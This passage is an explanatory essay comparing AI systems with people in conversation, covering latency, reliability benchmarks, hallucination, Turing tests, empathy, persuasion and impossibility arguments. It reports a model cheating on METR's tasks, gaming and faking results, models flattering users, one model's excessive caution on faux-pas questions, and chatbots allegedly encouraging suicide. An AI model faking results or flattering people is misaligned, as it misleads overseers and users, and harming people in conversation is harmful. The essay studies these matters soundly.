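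The evidence that people are faster than AI systems in conversation is strongest for perception. The best system in *TurnBench* took 994 milliseconds to detect that someone was interrupting, while the fastest human reactions take 100 to 200 milliseconds, although recognising an interruption is harder than reacting to a beep.

### The partner's pace

A second claim is that speed beyond the human level adds little to conversation, because people can only listen so fast. In a ten-minute phone call where the assistant speaks 20 times, for example, cutting its delay from 2 seconds to 0.2 saves 36 seconds and makes the call far less awkward. Cutting the delay from 0.2 seconds to zero saves only another 4 seconds, less than 1% of the call. Talking faster wouldn't help either, because 85 tokens per second is nearly 4,000 words a minute, far more than a listener can follow.

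A human partner's pace limits how much the two can say to each other, but not how much work a model can do for each reply. While a caller spends half a minute describing a fault, a model that reads 10,000 tokens per second could read a 300-page manual twice. A human adviser who didn't know the manual would have to call back. OpenAI suggests a similar use for its fast service, with an assistant resolving a complicated customer problem during the call even if it takes several steps.

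### Many conversations at once

A support worker can switch between a few text chats but can't handle two phone calls at once. AI hardware handles many conversations at once because, after a chip fetches some of the model's weights, it can use them to calculate the next token for every conversation in a batch.

Artificial Analysis measures a system's combined output separately from the speed each request gets. Nvidia lists a combined 93,071 tokens per second for gpt-oss 120B, one of OpenAI's open models, on a server with eight B200 chips. That would be enough for about 26,000 voices talking at once at the pace of human speech.

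The practical number is much lower. If the model wrote ten tokens of reasoning for each one it spoke, the server could support about 2,400 voices. Memory may be a tighter limit, since every conversation needs its own key-value cache. With a model built like Llama 3.3, 10,000 tokens of conversation need about 3.3 gigabytes, so the server's 1,440 gigabytes could hold roughly 400 such conversations alongside the model's weights. Recognising and synthesising speech also takes computing power, and replies slow down as the server handles more callers.

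A machine that handles even 400 calls at once does the work of a large call centre. Handling calls in parallel doesn't make each conversation faster, but fewer callers have to queue. Someone who would have spent twenty minutes on hold gets an answer sooner, even if the system pauses for two seconds before every reply.

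## How dependable are AI systems in conversation?

An airline that lets an AI system change bookings needs it to work for nearly every customer who makes the same request. If the system succeeds in 90% of attempts and its failures are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of handling eight requests without a failure.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues named this measure pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024). It is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test. Programmers already used a similarly named measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 90% system has a pass@8 of 99.999999%. That number matters when someone can check every attempt and keep the best, as with a computer program, but a customer can't discard an attempt that cancelled the wrong flight.

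Systems with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. A system that always handles nine kinds of request and never handles a tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%. The airline can send the tenth kind to a person, but if any request might fail, it doesn't know which ones to check.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

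C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, it is 9/45, or 20%. With ten successes it is 100%. Averaged over many tasks, these rough estimates come out right.

### Customer service

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change an order or a flight. The AI agent can read and edit a database and must follow a list of company rules. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. This check is quick and objective,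 but it misses some errors. An agent that returned the bottle without asking her to confirm would break the rules and still pass.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was about 25%. If every shop task had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been 2% (0.61^8), so it must have handled some tasks very consistently and others erratically or not at all.

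Newer models score highly on the original kind of test. τ²-bench, the first successor to τ-bench, added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to change some settings and the agent has to explain how. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), agents succeeded 18 to 25 percentage points less often when they had to guide a user than when they could act alone. Yet in December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of these phone-support tasks. A system with that average must have a pass^8 of at least 90%. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since built a harder test in which a bank's agent must find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised collection of documents. In March 2026, the best model completed only about a quarter of those tasks.

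Agents were much less dependable when they had to speak. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave full-duplex voice agents 278 tasks. The agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85%. The simulated callers made some mistakes, but Ray and colleagues traced 79–90% of the failures they examined to the agents. These results are from March, so they don't cover GPT-Live. *DuplexWorld* has since applied pass^k to voice agents, and *τ-Multilingual* (2026) tests them in several languages.

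The scores are less exact than they look. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the original still contains tasks with no solution or no single right outcome, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) raises a bigger concern, concluding that the simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones, who may be vaguer, angrier or wrong about what they ordered.

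Yao and colleagues also published no score for human staff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures as giving wrong information, breaking company rules, leaving transactions unfinished and misunderstanding what the customer wants. Human call-centre staff make these mistakes too. Without a human baseline, a failure rate of 15% doesn't show that people would do better. Even trained experts are inconsistent, and fingerprint examiners repeat only about 90% of their own verdicts.

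### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely state everything they want in one message. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how AI models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

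Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation several times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs got about 15% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to give a full answer before they had all the facts and then build on it even when later messages showed it was wrong. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from splitting the instruction across messages and had little to do with the wording.

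In a further experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight parts, and both models they tested became much less reliable with only two parts. They concede that a user who reveals one fact per turn can seem unrealistic and adversarial. Real users often leave out only minor details. A user who notices that a chat has gone wrong can usually get better results by starting a new one and putting everything into the first message.

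Newer models handle long exchanges better, although the evidence comes from different tests. Scale AI's MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows earlier instructions, uses what the user has told it, keeps track of successive edits and avoids contradicting itself. In August 2025, OpenAI reported scores of about 70% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The phone-support test that GPT-5.2 took also required many turns. Neither test measures how much worse a model performs when a request arrives in pieces, because neither also presents the same task in a single message for comparison.

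A human baseline would also be useful here. People jump to conclusions too, but a competent human assistant who gets an incomplete request will usually ask for the missing details.

### Questions a model cannot answer

A dependable speaker admits to not knowing something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is

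wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one. It doesn't mean that half of its answers were wrong.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | October |
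| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | November |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus gave more correct answers but almost four times as many false ones. People who can check the answers might prefer Opus, but Carbon is safer for those who will act on them straight away.

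Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

The test measures what a model knows without looking anything up. Searching the web would help with many of the questions, but a model has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that reads MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means the Model Context Protocol. The firm lists no human score. An honest person would decline most of the questions, since nobody is expert in all of these fields, but people also bluff. A rate of 4% shows that a model can at least learn to rarely guess wrong, although some researchers have offered proofs that hallucination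 is unavoidable.

### Flattery

A model can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, and a model that learns from those ratings also learns to agree. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five leading assistants and found that they would often abandon a correct answer if the user merely questioned it.

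In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

Flattery is one fault for which AI can be compared with people. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and people responded when someone described something they had done. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the person mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Satisfaction scores are therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, and a company that trains its models to raise those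 scores may make it worse. These results are stronger evidence against AI than most failure rates because people faced the same situations and did better, though newer models may flatter less.

### Long conversations and the lawsuits

Agreement can become more dangerous as a chat gets longer. The model's earlier replies stay in its context window and it tends to stay consistent with them, so a small concession to a false belief can lead to a larger one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones.

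That month, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and helped him make plans. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

According to Tech Policy Press, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the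 states on rules for the whole industry.

The lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are, because they describe only cases that ended badly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. If one in a thousand received a seriously harmful reply, more than a thousand people would be affected every week. OpenAI also reported that its latest model behaved as intended in over 95% of long conversations that the company had chosen for their difficulty. But the clinicians who judged its replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Nobody has comparable figures for how often friends, relatives or strangers on the internet respond badly to someone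 in the same state.

### Half the time and four times in five

Another kind of test shows how far dependable performance trails peak ability. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, gives AI agents software tasks and measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons are measured in the human expert's time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

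Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these figures from METR's data file in October 2026, when the file had no results for models released after April:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
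| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The 50% horizon, the length of task that the best models complete half the time, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR finds a very similar trend for the 80% horizon, which is four to ten times shorter and isn't catching up. At that rate, the 80% horizon lags by nine to fourteen months, so in about a year the best models should succeed four times in five on tasks of the length they manage half the time today.

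An 80% success rate would still be far too low for most conversations. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives tasks of about three and a half minutes for Mythos Preview. METR doesn't publish such figures, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The 99% estimate also calls for caution because human time in that range barely predicts whether AI will succeed.

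The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Because people fail at these tasks too, a horizon measured at 80% success doesn't compare a model with someone who always succeeds.

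Cheating has made the newest models harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The cheating itself may matter more than the horizon for conversation, because a capable system that fakes results is still undependable.

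### From software to conversation

Performance on software tasks is only indirect evidence of how well an AI system deals with people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents, are scored by a computer and rarely penalize a single mistake. In conversation, the other person reacts to what is said, success is often a matter of opinion and one careless sentence can do lasting damage. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work may change partway through a job and that people may disagree about whether it was done well.

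METR has begun to test judgment too. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This scoring task compares models directly with people and is closer to conversation than debugging is, though it is still quite different from comforting a friend.

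AI agents also perform worse in records of everyday work than in METR's software tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's results would predict tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining difference, which is at least threefold, to the messiness of real work.

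AI systems are also getting better at real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Their success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If reliability differs that much between two technical jobs in the same company, a score on either is weak evidence of how the same system would treat an upset customer.

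## How well do AI systems understand and handle people?

An AI system that often fails may still be very good with people when it succeeds. The oldest proposed test of this skill is the imitation game in Turing's (1950) *Computing machinery and intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that voices don't give the players away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and checking whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

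In the usual modern version of the Turing test, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, and both claim to be human. If interrogators choose the machine as the human half the time, they are doing no better than guessing, and the machine passes.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogators and as the human witness. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen gave all the language models background information and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to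 check that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

In a later experiment with 205 online participants, every game lasted fifteen minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
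| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges mistook it for the real person in 73% of the five-minute games. Student judges could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, but most still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

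A machine can seem more human than a human because interrogators compare both witnesses with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old. The test therefore measures how well a system matches people's expectations, which is a real but narrow social skill.

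### Longer games and harder judges

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a machine that briefly fools many people might not fool a trained judge for hours. The fifteen-minute games address only part of this objection. Jones and Bergen list longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts as future work.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had judges try to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail, because training data contains less Finnish and the everyday spoken language differs a lot from the written one. Instead of giving the model a persona, they had it write its own instructions for passing as human. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did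 worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

This is weaker support for AI than it looks. The median judge asked only five questions, and everyone was answering someone else's questions at the same time, so an hour-long game involved less than an hour of conversation with each partner. The model also had help matching the length of the human's answers. With so few judges, the result is consistent with people being right between about 35% and 67% of the time. Still, it suggests that a model can pass when the judges aren't American and researchers haven't carefully written a persona for it.

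Judges may do better if they share a specialised way of life. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Working out what others believe

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking about false beliefs. For example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. To answer correctly that she thinks it contains chocolate, test-takers have to set aside their own knowledge that it contains popcorn.

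Language models learned to answer such questions, but in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that changing a detail could easily make them fail. If the bag is transparent, for example, the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed the original questions but failed many altered ones. This suggested that it had learned the usual form of the puzzle and was not working out what the character could see.

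People fail altered questions too, which weakens the objection. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with 1,907 people. Of those people, 757 answered altered false-belief questions, and they failed on half of the alterations. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on unaltered false-belief questions, irony, hints and stories involving misdirection.

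GPT-4 did worse than people on only one test in the set, which was about faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but usually replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked which was more likely, it got every story right, so its problem was excessive caution. Llama 2 outscored people on the original test, but follow-up questions suggested that its high score came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

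Newer models handle altered test questions better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new altered questions that models could not have seen in training, and found that models that reason before answering were consistently more robust to the changes. They attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer and see no sign of a new way of understanding minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the performance of leading models as brittle, but it also reports an experiment on two small models that found internal activity tracking a character's belief separately from the facts. Changing that activity changed the models' answers, even on other kinds of theory-of-mind question. This is evidence that these models use some representation of what others believe, whether or not it resembles a person's.

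Handling people also requires acting on such knowledge. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe Ava is in the break room, a model could let him see her there, send him out and then move her. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its results varied more than the humans' when the same problem was set in a different place, such as a military base instead of a hotel. The 40 participants used a drag-and-drop screen. They were a somewhat select group because they had first passed two simple tasks.

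Models also do well at multiple-choice questions about feelings. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the models and people did not take them under the same conditions. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can beat people at judging how to behave in a social situation. Much of the difficulty in real conversation is noticing the facts that matter, which the written descriptions in all these tests have already picked out.

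### Comfort from a machine

Some of AI's best results come from replying to people who are worried or upset. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and gave them to ChatGPT. Health professionals, who didn't know the source of each reply, rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors wrote about 50 words on average and ChatGPT about 210, so some of the difference may be only because the doctors were volunteers with less time.

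In four experiments published in 2025 by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences along with replies from an AI and from people, who in one experiment were trained crisis-line workers. The readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written them. However, they were judging replies to somebody else, and a single written reply hardly tests a crisis worker's ability to keep a frightened caller on the line or notice danger.

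People respond less favorably to a reply when they think an AI wrote it. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other participants, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues isolated the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, but participants found them more empathetic and supportive when they were labeled as human. The effect was weaker if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

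The results are compatible. AI often writes better replies than people do, but labeling the replies as AI-written reduces this advantage. In the experiments with outside readers, the advantage was large enough that some of it remained after labeling.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is easier to measure than empathy because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater, though the uncertainty range was wide (26% to 161%). Without those details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

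In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers, some of them wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%. Claude was better at promoting both right and wrong answers.

However, a combined analysis from the same year by Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel found almost no average difference between AI and people (0.02 standard deviations) across seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies varied a lot in their models and formats, so AI could still be better in some settings, such as a live conversation with personal details, and worse in others.

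In the largest persuasion experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, but did not compare the models with human persuaders. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A good adviser would not want to persuade people this way, so a high persuasion score is not always a sign of social skill.

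In an earlier experiment with 4,955 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages by GPT-4 with messages by human persuasion experts. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. They reported in a draft that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as typical human comments, but abandoned publication in 2025 after users protested that nobody had asked for their consent.

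On this evidence, AI already does better than typical people at passing as human in a short text chat, answering written questions about emotions, and writing a comforting reply. It is also more persuasive than they are in some live text conversations. AI most clearly exceeds experts at writing a single supportive message, where outside readers preferred its replies to those of crisis-line workers and doctors. It roughly matches experts at writing political messages. None of these comparisons covers a relationship that lasts for months.

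### What text leaves out

The most obvious omission from the Turing test is voice, which Turing deliberately excluded. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to short recorded conversations and judge whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners took the nine AI voice systems for human 7–31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The researchers had evened out the pauses, so slow replies do not explain the gap. The systems came close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, they rarely hesitated, and they expressed emotion weakly.

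Listeners with the most experience of AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those with the least. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text. These voice systems all date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't include GPT-Live.

The ability to read faces is harder to test fairly. In 2024, Zohar Elyoseph and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard test of 36 photographs of people's eyes, in which it had to choose one of four words for each person's state of mind. It got 26 right on one attempt and 27 on another, about the human average. But a cropped photograph is much simpler than a face that changes during a conversation, and an expression doesn't always reveal what someone feels.

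In a group conversation, a speaker has to judge whom a remark is for and when to stay quiet. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a Turing test with several people and several AIs, because the classic version captures little of natural conversation. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared real group discussions with ones written by a model picked the real one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the model wrote every part, which is easier in one respect than joining a real discussion, because no other speaker can do anything unexpected.

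Friends are harder to fool with an imitation because they share a history with the person and know what to look for. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one of the authors from ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden partners and had to say which was the author. They picked the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

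The game also limited how much players could draw on their shared history. They had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could spot an AI imitation by asking about last year's birthday present. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another test in which AI imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Copying someone's style is also different from having a history with them. Assistants can store such a history but are still poor at telling which parts matter.

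An AI system with a calendar can be better than most people at remembering a promise to call on Tuesday. But a person who breaks a promise may lose a friend or a job, while an AI system has no reputation or money of its own to lose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the company accountable. Companies can also change or withdraw a system that has told a user it will always be there.

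### Are these the core of social life or just more skills?

One view is that a text test leaves out the most important part of handling people. The OECD experts count having a body and interacting over time as part of the full human ability. Segersven and Henttonen draw on a sociological tradition that reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that people become convincing members of a community by taking part in it for a long time, and that much of what they learn is never written down. If so, a model that learns from text should do well with strangers but badly with members of a particular community, such as rock climbers.

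The opposing view is that handling tone, faces and groups takes skills like any others, which researchers can measure and engineers can improve. The voice study scored 18 qualities, from emphasis to breathing, and developers can use such scores to improve the next system. The Finnish result also counts against treating tacit knowledge as a firm barrier, since the researchers chose Finland expecting the model to fail there. Sceptics who switch to a new test each time a machine passes the last one risk never saying what would change their minds.

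For tone, faces and groups, the second view seems stronger. Existing tests show where AI falls short, but they give no reason to think the gap is permanent. Shared history can be measured too, though that would take a study that follows the same people and systems for years. Accountability is different because it depends on what happens to someone who breaks their word, which is more a matter of law and social standing than of skill.

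Some people also prefer a human for reasons largely unrelated to performance. Rubin and colleagues found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI, and some were willing to wait for the human's reply. The label alone changed how people felt about AI-written replies, so an AI that wrote better replies would not necessarily change their preference.

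## Is there any proof that machine learning cannot get there?

No such proof exists. Several researchers have argued on mathematical grounds that AI can never match people, in conversation or more generally. A sound argument of this kind would settle the question however fast AI improves. But each of their arguments rules out only something that people can't do either or that a machine doesn't need to do.

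### Conversation as a complex system

The most sweeping argument comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In outline, they argue that:

1. Human intelligence, including conversation, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
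2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can match human intelligence.

In a complex system, as the term is used here, the parts can change roles, the boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting, and small initial differences can grow into large ones. The weather is a familiar example.

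Complex systems are also non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one case over time can differ from the average over many cases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a gamble in which a player's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% each round, with equal probability. The average gain is 5% a round, so if a very large number of players each started with $100, their average wealth after 100 rounds would be about $13,000. But a player who won exactly half the rounds would have about 50 cents left.

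A machine learning model can be trusted on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situation, so past data are never an adequate sample of the future.

The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so a model could learn them from past rounds and predict the next one as well as anybody could. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. If so, the real obstacle is that the odds change, and experiments are needed to measure how fast they change in ordinary conversation.

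Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied the argument to dialogue. They named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, conversations vary too much for any amount of data to be enough, and the words alone leave out much of what the speakers mean. Landgrebe told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that when customers asked why he didn't build chatbots, he said chatbots wouldn't work.

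Since then, judges in five-minute text chats have picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Landgrebe and Smith were writing about dialogue on any subject, which is much harder than a short chat with a stranger. But it is hard to see how a model trained on text could have got this far if lack of data and missing context were insurmountable.

### Does matching people require modelling the brain?

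Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes between simulating and emulating a person. A simulation produces the same results by any method, whereas an emulation also goes through the same internal steps. A pocket calculator simulates human addition without emulating it. Rapaport argues that AGI needs only simulation, with results within the range of human ability. For example, a self-driving car should be at least as safe as human drivers, but nobody needs a mathematical proof that it will never crash. He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from "no known mathematics can do this" to "no mathematics can" without proving the second claim.

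Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a similar distinction using hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to copy a particular person's mind.

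Simon also questions how well people cope with complex systems. They get through storms and market crashes with rough and often mistaken predictions. A computer might cope with rough models too, unless coping requires better predictions than these, in which case people can't cope either.

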